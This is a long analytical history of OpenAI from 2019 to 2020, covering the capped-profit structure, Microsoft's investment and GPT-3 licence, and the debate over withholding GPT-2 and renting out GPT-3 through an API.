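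The complaints that no investor would reach the cap and that OpenAI might raise it fit together over time, even though anyone sure of the first had no reason to worry about the second. While the company is worth little, the cap costs investors nothing and nobody bothers to fight it. Once the company's value approaches the cap, investors stand to gain enormously from its removal, and the nonprofit has the most to lose. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* made this argument in 2025: the caps mattered only if OpenAI did very well, so the effort to remove them suggested that investors now saw a real chance of reaching them.

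With a cap as high as 100 times the investment, OpenAI could hardly say that the limit was scaring investors away. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, later used this point to question the need to transfer control to a for-profit. Obsolete quotes him as saying that a cap of 100 "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds".

### Brockman's reply

Brockman answered the critics by describing how large the excess would be. Obsolete quotes him as writing that if OpenAI succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company", and in that case "all but a fraction is returned to the world". An OpenAI employee made nearly the same claim in a Hacker News comment that *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy* quotes without naming the employee. The employee stated the condition more explicitly, beginning with "if we do create AGI" where Brockman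 wrote only "if we succeed".

The nonprofit receives most of the money only if the sums are large enough. Suppose, again for illustration, that OpenAI owes all its investors and employees at most $100 billion. If it has $10 trillion to distribute, they receive 1% and the nonprofit receives the other 99%. If it has $1 trillion, they receive 10%. At $200 billion they receive half, and at $100 billion or less they receive everything.

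Brockman's argument is also a decent answer to the Observer's remark that the cap might as well not exist, because a limit that investors will probably never reach can still be very valuable to the nonprofit. Suppose there is a 2% chance that OpenAI earns $10 trillion and a 98% chance that it earns $20 billion. Investors and staff will almost certainly keep everything, but the nonprofit's 2% chance of receiving $9.9 trillion is worth $198 billion on average, about nine-tenths of OpenAI's expected earnings. Mowshowitz argued similarly in 2025 that most of the money OpenAI might make lay in futures where its profits exceeded $1 trillion.

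These conclusions depend on there being a real, if tiny, chance of an enormous payoff. If the chance of earning $10 trillion is 0.02%, the nonprofit's claim is worth about $2 billion and investors' claims about $20 billion. In 2019 nobody could say which figure was closer to the truth, and the people who laughed at the cap mostly thought the chance was negligible. Brockman's reply could not have persuaded them, because it assumed the success they doubted.

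Even if OpenAI did build AGI, it could create a great deal of value and keep very little of it. Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* noted that it was unclear how OpenAI's technology would generate enough to pay such returns. If several laboratories build AGI at about the same time, competition will push prices down and most of the benefit will go to customers. Chip makers and cloud companies may take much of the rest. The world could still be far richer, but those gains would not come through the nonprofit, and OpenAI's investors might never reach their caps.

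Gooen's scenario, in which OpenAI comes to dominate much of the economy, shows how large this assumption is. Altman seemed to accept the point in May 2025, when he explained why OpenAI wanted to drop the caps. Obsolete quotes him as saying they made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

The cap also had to stay in place until the returns arrived, which might be decades after the first investments. Brockman's sentence contained no promise that it would, and the announcement he co-wrote allowed OpenAI to revise the structure. If OpenAI lifted the cap shortly before investors reached it, the nonprofit would lose its claim to the excess, however much value OpenAI had created and captured.

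## April to December 2019: OpenAI's leaders explain, and Microsoft invests

OpenAI's leaders answered the first criticisms mainly in short comments and emails. In April and May 2019, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman gave longer explanations. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, and people could then compare those explanations with an actual deal.

### Brockman's interview with Lex Fridman

Brockman gave the fullest account in April, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Greg Brockman*. Fridman, an AI researcher, was sympathetic and said he didn't understand why profit should stop a company from doing good. Neither man mentioned the 100x multiple when they discussed the cap.

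According to Brockman, OpenAI's leaders began to realise around 2017 that building AGI would take "many billions of dollars", far more than they could raise as a nonprofit. He also said that OpenAI intended to scale up GPT-2 by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 and did not know what it would get, which gives some idea of why it expected to need so much money.

Brockman partly confirmed TechCrunch's objection that computing was already expensive in 2015. He said that when the founders discussed at a dinner that July whether it was too late to start a laboratory, they knew their resources would look small beside those of the big technology companies. Their estimate of how much AGI would cost changed later, around 2017.

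Brockman also said that OpenAI had spent about a year compiling the Charter, and that agreeing on its contents was the most important step towards designing a company that could raise the money. This fits Jack Clark's email about more than a year of internal discussion, but it also means the Charter was partly groundwork for OpenAI LP. There is a good case for settling principles before bringing in investors, but people who read the Charter in 2018 did not know that preparing for investment was one of its purposes.

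Brockman said OpenAI's leaders had looked at "every legal structure out there" and found none of them quite right. He didn't name any, but his objections to two are clear from the rest of the interview: a charity could not raise enough money, and an ordinary company owes so much to its shareholders that it cannot make some decisions. He did not discuss the public benefit corporation, which already existed in 2019 and which OpenAI adopted in 2025. However, that form does not by itself limit what shareholders can earn.

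Fridman asked what other paths OpenAI had considered and whether anyone inside had objected. Brockman talked instead about a tension in the Charter. OpenAI needed the competitive drive of a start-up to have a chance of building AGI, but its real aim was for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever built it. Later he said that employees had often stopped to say that something "seems like it's going in the wrong direction". The employees' posts that Irpan saw on Twitter were all cautiously supportive, so this is a hint that there was some dissent. Brockman gave no example and did not say whether an objection had ever changed the plan.

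His second argument did not depend on the price of computers. He said it is much easier to list for-profits than nonprofits that have had a huge impact. In his view, nonprofits are "very pure" but not enough happens in them, while too much sometimes happens in companies, and OpenAI was "picking a road in between". This claim is stronger than Sutskever's point about computing, since it implies that being a nonprofit would have held OpenAI back even if it had been rich, but it is also less convincing. University researchers did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology OpenAI relies on. Brockman would probably have replied that AI had since moved from universities into industry, as he also told Fridman, but that reply is again about money.

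### How the mission was supposed to bind

Fridman then asked why a company like OpenAI wouldn't keep all the power of an AGI for itself. "The charter," Brockman replied. When Fridman asked how the Charter worked from day to day, Brockman described the nonprofit's board, which had the final say and a duty to the mission, and then the staff, who held "the keys to the technical kingdom".

He said OpenAI tried to hire people who would act for the Charter even when it was somewhat against their own interests. He added that anyone could pull him, Altman or Sutskever aside to object, and that people did so all the time. He contrasted this with Google, where employees had acted collectively over Project Maven, a US military project to review drone footage.

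The staff were a real check, perhaps a better one than the voting rules, because a laboratory that depends on a few specialists cannot easily ignore them. But OpenAI LP had just given its staff a financial stake in its success. And although employees can easily talk to the boss in a company of about 100 people, OpenAI would not stay that size if it spent billions of dollars. Brockman admitted that OpenAI would have to work to preserve the culture.

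He also described the Charter's promise about rivals as more generous than it is. He said that if someone else pursuing the same mission was further ahead, OpenAI would help them succeed and would not try to leapfrog them. The Charter's commitment typically applies only when a rival is close to success, so OpenAI could keep competing with a rival that was well ahead but not yet close. Brockman added that OpenAI could not be alone in making this commitment and that other serious developers needed to make similar ones.

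He said that under the cap, if OpenAI built AGI, investors and employees would receive about as much as they would from "a pretty successful startup". This explained the cap more clearly than the March announcement had. OpenAI's leaders had designed it to keep returns at roughly that level if the company built AGI.

### Altman's revenue plan and the light cone

In May Altman spoke at an event held by StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital. The journalist Connie Loizos asked how OpenAI would make money, and suggested it might license its technology or customise algorithms for clients. Altman said OpenAI had never made any revenue, had no current plans to make any, and had no idea how it might one day do so. It had made "a soft promise to investors" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. When the audience laughed,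 Altman said that was all right, and that he actually believed this would happen. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), written for the AI Now Institute, opens with Altman's answer.

The answer became one of Altman's best-known remarks, and Levine (2025) still called the interview "famous" in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*. It was less of a departure than it sounded, because OpenAI's leaders had written in March that they hoped to work out how to create a return only after building safe AGI. Altman was describing the same plan more candidly. The plan is also not absurd under OpenAI's definition of AGI, since a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work should be able to write a business plan.

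But he did not explain how OpenAI would pay its bills before then. Merchant thinks he was serious, and that investors accepted what he said because years of very low interest rates had made them used to backing companies that promised enormous scale but had no sound business plan. That may explain how OpenAI attracted its first investors, but not how a company that expected to spend billions could keep going without revenue. By July, OpenAI's leaders had a different answer to that problem.

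Altman also defended the cap at the event. In response to a suggestion that 100 times was a lot, he said AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". In physics, an event's future light cone is everything that light from it could ever reach, so he was talking about all the value that anyone might ever create. He said it was "for sure not okay for one group of investors" to have that. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a later campaign to preserve the nonprofit's control, dates the quotation to 2020, but Data Center Dynamics reported it in July 2019.

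Altman's reasoning was much like Brockman's, and no more likely to persuade people who doubted that OpenAI would build AGI. To anyone who accepted that premise, though, his remark implied that no group of investors should hold uncapped shares in any company that might build AGI. Investors have held such shares in OpenAI since October 2025. Mowshowitz's post on that change repeats the quotation and adds, "I guess Altman is okay with that now?"

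### Microsoft's $1 billion

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership on 22 July 2019. Under the terms Microsoft (2019) listed, the companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new AI technologies. Brockman wrote in OpenAI's (2019) announcement that Microsoft would also be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had previously used several providers, according to *Microsoft has invested $1 billion in research lab OpenAI*.

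Bass (2019), in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that the money went to OpenAI LP, although OpenAI said the partnership was with the whole organisation. Some people immediately asked whether the investment was really cash, because a cloud company can also invest in a start-up by giving it credits for computing time. These credits cost the company less than their face value, and the start-up can't spend them anywhere else.

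Brockman denied this. Data Center Dynamics quotes him as saying that the investment was cash, "not Azure credits", and that OpenAI would definitely spend it within five years. That is at least $200 million a year, more than all the donations OpenAI had ever raised. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft might pay out the money over a decade or more, according to a New York Times report quoted by The Next Web. The two statements are compatible because the deal was a capital commitment, according to Packt Hub, a site for programmers. Microsoft promised the full sum, and OpenAI could call for it as needed.

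Brockman's distinction between cash and credits mattered less than he made it sound. Cash is better, since OpenAI could use it to pay researchers, but Altman said most of the billion would go on computing power, which OpenAI had agreed to buy from Microsoft. If OpenAI spent $800 million on Azure, Microsoft would record $800 million in sales to a company it had funded. Microsoft would recover only part of that money, because it would have to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity, but it would also keep its stake in OpenAI and gain a famous customer. The Next Web thought Microsoft expected to get all the money back, which goes further than Altman's "most".

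### The stake, the board seat and the secret cap

Brockman told Kahn by email that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake in OpenAI LP. Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet taken it. The seat deserved more attention than it got, because OpenAI's leaders kept citing that board as the main check on investors.

The voting rules announced in March were a poor fit for this arrangement. They limited directors who held financial stakes themselves, but did not mention directors whose employers held them. Reid Hoffman was already in a similar position because he sat on the boards of both the OpenAI nonprofit and Microsoft, as the data scientist Boykis (2019) pointed out that October in *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube*. This does not show that Hoffman put Microsoft's interests first, and he may have stood aside from the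 decision, but neither company addressed the matter in its announcement.

OpenAI capped Microsoft's return but would not disclose the limit. Data Center Dynamics calculated that Microsoft could earn up to $100 billion at the published multiple of 100. However, OpenAI told Kahn that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so Microsoft's multiple was probably lower. A multiple of 20, for instance, would have limited its return to $20 billion.

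OpenAI had always planned to negotiate caps individually, so a separate cap for Microsoft broke no promise. But because Microsoft's cap was secret, outsiders could not work out how much OpenAI's best-known investor might receive before any of the returns on its stake went to the nonprofit.

### An option to license

In July Brockman returned to the March statement that OpenAI was not working on commercial products. He wrote in OpenAI's announcement that the most obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

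Limiting Microsoft's rights to technology short of AGI was important to OpenAI because it kept Microsoft from claiming AGI itself, which was supposed to benefit everyone. Microsoft left the limit out of its press release and wrote only of "new AI technologies". Neither company explained who would decide whether a system counted as AGI, even though that decision would determine when Microsoft's rights ended.

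Kahn asked how this fitted with OpenAI's founding philosophy. Brockman saw no contradiction and replied that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI, and if licensing something was contrary to the mission, "we won't do it". In October he similarly said Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products if OpenAI chose to license it.

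If the contract matched his description, Microsoft could not force OpenAI to hand over a model that OpenAI thought dangerous. That was a substantial protection, and many critics of the deal overlooked it. But it depended on OpenAI being able to afford to refuse. OpenAI had just explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing and meant to cover its costs by licensing. If it refused a licence, it would probably have to replace the lost income with money from investors, perhaps from Microsoft.

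The deal did not break the letter of the March promise about products, because Microsoft would build and sell them. But OpenAI had clearly changed its position on timing. In March its leaders hoped to leave the question of returns until after AGI, and in May Altman said there were no plans for revenue. By July OpenAI planned to earn revenue before AGI. A defender could argue that licence fees to pay for research are not the same as a return for investors, and Brockman did describe the fees as funding. The plan is harder to reconcile with Altman's answer in May. Companies usually take months to negotiate a deal of this size, so he may well have been talking to Microsoft already.

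The distinction between licensing and making products did not last long either. Fortune reported OpenAI's first product on 11 June 2020, less than eleven months after Brockman wrote that building one would mean changing OpenAI's focus. Later that year, OpenAI licensed its language model GPT-3 to Microsoft.

### Reactions to the deal

The Microsoft announcement was the highest-scoring OpenAI story of 2019 on Hacker News, according to Plushcap. It scored well above the second-place story, on the music generator MuseNet, and got about four times as many points as the March announcement that had made the investment possible.

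Bass called the deal "an about-face of sorts". Some AI researchers had valued OpenAI as a counterweight to the large corporations that were hiring away talent and hoarding computing power and data. Microsoft, one of those corporations, was now an investor in OpenAI, its only cloud provider and its preferred sales partner. Bass also acknowledged that a partner with more than $100 billion in cash was a quick way to meet OpenAI's need for funds.

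The deep-learning researcher Stephen Merity wrote, "What is OpenAI? I don't know anymore," in a tweet that The Next Web reproduced. He accused OpenAI of using the goodwill it had earned as a nonprofit while "silently giving out equity for years", and of now planning to license closed technology through a third party by dividing it into pre-AGI and post-AGI. His tweet gave no evidence for the charge about equity, which is hard to reconcile with the charity's certificate of incorporation, because the certificate allowed it no stock. His point about the dividing line was better, because everything OpenAI had built so far was pre-AGI, and a rule that withheld only AGI from Microsoft therefore withheld none of OpenAI's existing technology.

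François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, was mostly annoyed by the rhetoric. In July he tweeted that many people in the field were confused by OpenAI's change to a for-profit, its Azure partnership and its "cult-like, beyond-parody PR" about the light cone. Altman had brought up the light cone to explain why investors' returns should be limited, but Chollet took it as a reason not to take OpenAI seriously. Chollet worked for a competitor, though he was tweeting in a personal capacity.

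Others looked for more ordinary motives. Cade Metz of the New York Times thought both companies wanted "a little PR". The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted by Packt Hub, saw the new structure and Microsoft's investment only as "a victory for capital". Ben Recht asked why Microsoft needed OpenAI when it already had its own respected research laboratory. James Wang, an analyst at the investment firm ARK Invest, had a plausible explanation. He thought Microsoft wanted developers to think of Azure when they trained AI, and that the deal offered OpenAI funding and some control over hardware.

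Packt Hub also expected OpenAI to publish fewer detailed papers and less code, because keeping its innovations private would make them easier to sell. Data Center Dynamics presumed that OpenAI would not open-source whatever Microsoft commercialised. Both forecasts followed from the terms of the deal, since a company has little reason to pay for a licence to software that anyone can download.

Boykis made the boldest prediction. She found it hard to see how OpenAI could avoid "getting pulled into whatever Microsoft wants it to do", and suggested this might include military work, because Microsoft had just won a $10 billion cloud contract from the US Department of Defense. She also wondered whether OpenAI would feel pressure to produce attention-grabbing results to keep Microsoft happy. Her example was a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. Critics accused OpenAI of overselling the hand,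 which succeeded 60% of the time, and 20% with the hardest scrambles.

The robot hand is a poor example, because OpenAI had been working on it since May 2017, two years before Microsoft invested. Boykis also exaggerated when she wrote that the deal had made the nonprofit effectively an arm of Microsoft. Microsoft held a minority stake and had not taken its board seat. Her more general argument was sound, because Microsoft could influence OpenAI without a majority stake or the right to give orders. It supplied the computers, was first in line to sell the results, and had the money for the next round of funding.

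### "More capital than any non-profit has ever raised"

It was soon clear that there would be another funding round. On 3 October 2019 Altman told TechCrunch's Disrupt conference that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, compared this with United Way, which describes itself as the world's largest privately funded nonprofit and takes in $4.6 billion a year. Microsoft's investment was less than a quarter of that. Vanian noted that the comparison with United Way was not quite fair, because OpenAI was now raising money through a for-profit company.

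Altman seemed confident that the money would be well spent. He said of software that learns, "We figured out how to do it," and compared this to working out how to get to the moon. Vanian pointed out that several AI experts thought AGI was at least decades away.

His remark strengthened OpenAI's explanation for the change in March, since no charity could expect to raise that much from donors. It also gave the critics more reason to worry about a second restructuring, since each new investor could ask for better terms. Altman was right about the amount. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a single round, which Merchant describes as the largest in venture capital history.

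## From GPT-2 to the GPT-3 licence: was OpenAI closing its research?

Packt Hub expected Microsoft's investment to make OpenAI publish less. But researchers had started arguing about OpenAI's openness in February 2019, five months before that deal and a month before the public knew OpenAI would take investors.

### What OpenAI held back in February 2019

The argument began with GPT-2, a language model. Such a program learns to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue almost any passage. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages and described it on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of that size, but kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would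 use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam.

OpenAI called its decision on GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that slowing them down would give the field more time to discuss what to publish. It also indicated that GPT-2 might not be the last case, quoting the Charter's warning that safety concerns would reduce its publishing and saying that it expected such concerns to grow.

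Many machine-learning researchers were unimpressed. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) quotes Sam Bowman of New York University as saying the move "feels like a worst-of-both-worlds compromise", because it slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. OpenAI's post thanks Bowman for comments on a draft, so OpenAI may have heard this criticism before publishing. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, thought the risks were still very far off. VentureBeat reported that she accused OpenAI of hurting students and academics with the fewest resources while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

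The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI withheld GPT-2, though it took no position on whether the model should have been released. A few journalists had used the full model before the announcement, while academics had to take OpenAI's word that it was dangerous, and OpenAI had published a short list of risks instead of a proper assessment. EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". Security researchers use it for keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, but no manufacturer could fix society's weakness for fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. EFF worried more that private laboratories, which already had commercial reasons to hoard code and data, would see OpenAI's example as permission to do so.

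In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Zhang (2019) argued that secrecy was the wrong remedy. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Photoshop, for example, has done limited damage because everyone knows photographs can be faked. By this reasoning, OpenAI should have shown people what GPT-2 could do, perhaps after a short delay with a fixed end date.

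This works better for a single forged photograph than for text in bulk. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, pointed out that disinformation campaigns work partly by making a view seem widely shared, which sways people. A text generator would let someone fake that support without hiring thousands of writers, and knowing that such programs exist does not tell a reader which comments are real. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, at a time when people relied heavily on social media for the truth.

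Lowe also discussed the popular theory that OpenAI had withheld the model to get frightening headlines, and admitted that outsiders could not rule it out. He personally believed OpenAI, but he had interned there in 2017 and knew many of the people, so his trust is weak evidence for readers who didn't know them. His better argument was that the question of harmful research deserved an answer even if OpenAI had raised it out of greed.

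People who worked on AI policy mostly agreed with him. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they were largely positive about the attempt to develop publication rules, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. They and EFF cared more about the precedent than about the model.

### The capped profit as part of the same turn

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company 25 days after announcing GPT-2. Irpan thought the attacks on the company were just an extension of the attacks on the model. He wrote that people who already disliked OpenAI's publicity saw the new structure as another example of a trend of "burning research goodwill to funnel money into GPUs", the chips that laboratories use to train AI.

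In February these critics had a theory but could not give OpenAI much of a motive. Lowe could suggest only that publicity might bring a nonprofit more donations. In March they learned of the new company, which OpenAI's leaders had been discussing for over a year, according to Clark. So when those leaders withheld GPT-2, they probably knew that they would soon want investors' attention. The new company would also eventually need something to sell, which was a more ordinary reason for secrecy.

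The two suspicions don't fit together very well, because if GPT-2 was mostly hype, OpenAI had little to sell. The timing also doesn't show which motive came first. OpenAI could point out that its Charter, released ten months before GPT-2, predicted that it would publish less. But the Charter was partly groundwork for raising money, so the prediction and the search for capital date from the same period.

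### The staged release

OpenAI's later handling of GPT-2 is better evidence than the timing. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review noted, it adopted the term "staged release" for a plan to publish larger versions one at a time and look for misuse after each. It released a 345-million-parameter version that month and a 774-million-parameter version, half the full size, in August. It also shared the full model with selected research partners, which partly answered EFF's complaint about academics.

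By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model over five times as large. The critics had been right that others could copy it, but nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. The software company Hugging Face had explicitly adopted a similar staged approach to releasing its work. So had the Allen Institute for AI, whose head, Oren Etzioni, had disputed OpenAI's need for investors. OpenAI could count this as success, since it had wanted to buy time, but EFF had feared that others would imitate its approach.

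OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" (The Verge, 2019). It also cited a survey by its partners at Cornell University, in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. The half-size model, which was already public, scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

But OpenAI also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four kinds of extremism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had written in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. It released the model with some of the original worries unresolved, partly because holding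 it back no longer achieved much.

Concern about misuse, together with a wish to be seen setting a good precedent, explains OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 better than profit does. OpenAI gave the model away less than four months after Microsoft's investment, which is hard to explain if it had withheld the model in order to sell it. Admittedly, it gave up little by then, because several competitors could build their own. A desire for publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, since OpenAI could get headlines by withholding the model in February and still release it in November. But publicity alone would not have required months of studies by outside researchers.

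### Hao's investigation and Musk's first comments

By February 2020, when MIT Technology Review published Karen Hao's investigation of OpenAI, complaints about the company's secrecy extended well beyond GPT-2. Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. Many of the insiders asked her not to name them because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation. She concluded that OpenAI's private conduct did not match its public image, and that fierce competitiveness and growing pressure for funding had eroded its ideals of transparency and collaboration.

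*OpenAI Under Fire* reports that OpenAI had given the public full access to early work such as Gym, its 2016 software for training AI by trial and error. More recently it had kept some projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press. Hao also wrote that most of OpenAI's breakthroughs had come from applying far more computing power to techniques from other laboratories. GPT-2, for example, used the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. OpenAI had therefore gained a good deal from research that others had published, while becoming less open about its own work.

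Her account of the culture bears on Brockman's claim that staff could hold OpenAI's leaders to the Charter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted her finding that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter, which Brockman recited "like scripture". Such a policy gives employees who think the leaders have broken the Charter a reason to keep quiet, because whoever sets their pay also decides what following it means. A defender could say the policy also shows that OpenAI took its principles seriously.

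Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher who had criticised OpenAI before, thought the article had the tone of a hit piece without any revelation to justify it. Non-disclosure agreements are normal at technology companies, and a laboratory could use them because it fears misuse or because it fears competitors. But safety does little to explain the ban on talking to journalists, because an employee can describe how a company makes decisions without giving anyone a dangerous model. The ban protected OpenAI's image and perhaps its fundraising.

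Holmes reported in *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to Business Insider's request for comment. Hao later reported that Altman told staff by email that the article was bad but not catastrophic. Altman agreed that it was fair to criticize the gap between OpenAI's image and reality, but he defended the new structure and greater confidentiality as sensible adaptations. He proposed adjusting what OpenAI told the public rather than how it worked.

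Musk responded on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open" and that his confidence in its safety was "not high". He singled out Dario Amodei, one of its senior researchers. The two complaints conflict if openness means releasing models, because a laboratory that is careless about safety should perhaps release fewer of them, but they are consistent if Musk wanted outsiders to be able to check what OpenAI was doing. He did not say which he meant. Tesla, which he ran, competed with OpenAI for AI researchers. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of the year and co-founded Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused rival.

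### Renting out GPT-3

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about it but did not let anyone download the model. Instead, on 11 June 2020, it launched an API through which customers could send text to GPT-3 and receive its continuation. Hern (2020), in the Guardian article *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, described this as renting out a tool that OpenAI had once considered too dangerous to release.

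The description runs two models together. OpenAI had called GPT-2 dangerous, and by then anyone could download GPT-2. But GPT-3 was the more capable of the two, so readers could fairly ask why OpenAI was now willing to sell access to it. OpenAI (2020) addressed this in a set of questions and answers, which it last updated that September. It gave three reasons for choosing an API over releasing the model:

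- Selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used them directly, while an API would make them available to small ones.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse by withdrawing access, which it could not do once people had copies.

The point about size was true. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics chip of the time could hold. This was a good reason to offer an API but not to withhold the model, because OpenAI could have done both. Universities and cloud companies with enough hardware could have run their own copies, while everyone else used the API.

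Only money and concern about misuse explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3 to itself, and OpenAI gave both as reasons. It listed the commercial reason first, so critics did not have to infer one, as they had with GPT-2. If cloud companies had been able to download GPT-3, they could have sold the same service, probably for less.

There is also decent evidence that OpenAI meant what it said about misuse. It opened the API only to approved customers and reviewed their products before launch. It asked how open-ended each product was, because it believed that a tool that could write anything for anyone was easier to abuse than one with a narrow purpose. It said it would cut off customers who used GPT-3 for spam, harassment or deception. A company that cared only about revenue would presumably have turned fewer people away, although a shortage of computers would also have produced a waiting list.

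Outside researchers had less access to GPT-3 than to GPT-2. They could download GPT-2, examine its parameters, retrain it and publish the results without asking anybody. Anyone who wanted to test GPT-3, including OpenAI's critics, needed the company's permission to use the API, and could study only the text the model produced, for as long as OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI set up an academic programme but started with what it called "a very limited number of researchers", and gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

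Brockman said in Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020) that GPT-3 and the API gave OpenAI its first general-purpose system "that's immediately commercially valuable". This supports the view that OpenAI had little to gain in 2019 by keeping GPT-2 for sale. Brockman's claim is slightly exaggerated, because Deep TabNine, a tool for programmers, was already using GPT-2 to complete code in July 2019.

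*Why the nonprofit OpenAI made GPT-3 a commercial product* compared the API with what Brockman had written about products in July 2019, and found clear signs that OpenAI was becoming a product company, at least in part. OpenAI answered that products were one way to secure enough funding, and that it would learn about safety by watching how people used its models. The safety argument is reasonable, since nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose text generator. But it does not explain why access had to be a product, because OpenAI could also have learned by giving researchers free access.

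### Why some people wanted OpenAI to be less open

Some of the people most worried about AI did not share the critics' view of openness. In August 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum long interested in whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity, debated whether OpenAI was making that outcome more likely. The person who started the discussion saw OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a point in its favour and its heavy investment in making AI more capable as a point against it. Another point against it was that its results might draw more people into the same work.

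One participant, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, agreed that the "Open" in OpenAI's name no longer fitted but thought this was an improvement. He believed that giving everyone access to powerful AI would make things worse, and that OpenAI was right to move from spreading access to spreading benefits. EFF and Zhang had assumed that people would adapt to a harmful model once they understood it. That is plausible for fake news, but much less so for a system that could kill everyone before anyone could adapt. The disagreement was partly about GPT-2 and GPT-3, which nobody seriously expected to kill everyone, and partly about the habits OpenAI should form before it built a system that might.

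The same participant also defended the capped-profit company. He had once spent an hour looking for improvements to its structure and found none. He ranked the cap fairly low among its safeguards and the nonprofit board's control highest, particularly because investors did not choose the board, as they would in a normal company. His ranking was unusual, since most of the public argument in March 2019 had been about the cap's multiple of 100. But it was sensible, because a board can stop a dangerous project before OpenAI makes money from it, when a cap has no effect yet on what investors receive.

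He was not very worried that profit would make OpenAI reckless, because a company that built an uncontrollable AGI would be destroyed along with everyone else, whereas a cigarette company can prosper while its customers die. He thought wishful thinking was the greater danger. Another participant replied that money could encourage wishful thinking by pushing a laboratory slightly further while everything still looked fine. The reply applies to cautious laboratories as much as to reckless ones, because few people believe they are taking the fatal step.

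Others had mixed views. One participant said OpenAI's release practices and capped profits had impressed him, because the company seemed to be acting against its short-term interests. But he also saw a strong case that it was doing harm overall, because it appeared to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible. Someone could therefore support OpenAI's decisions to withhold models and still object to it raising money to build more.

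### The exclusive licence

A month later OpenAI gave Microsoft a better deal than it gave anyone else. On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3" for use in its own products and services. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that this would help Microsoft expand its AI platform in a way that "democratizes AI technology", and that he wanted everyone from researchers to hobbyists to have access to the platform.

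OpenAI (2020) announced the same agreement without using the word "exclusive". It presented the licence as part of the 2019 partnership and promised that the deal would have "no impact on continued access" through the API, for which it had received tens of thousands of applications. Other customers could still send text to GPT-3 and build products on the replies, while Microsoft could use the technology itself in its own business. No other company could get the same terms if "exclusively" had its usual meaning, but CNN (2020) found it unclear how much exclusivity Microsoft would have.

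MIT Technology Review reported the licence in *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020). The subheading contrasted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity with the result: "Now it's simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world." Musk tweeted that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

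The subheading leaves out the API customers, who also benefited. Musk's first charge is fair, but "captured" went beyond the evidence, because Microsoft owned a minority stake and the licence covered only one model. Still, OpenAI depended on Microsoft in several ways. It had trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer that Microsoft built for it, and it ran the API on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft was now also a customer for the model and a likely competitor of the other businesses using it.

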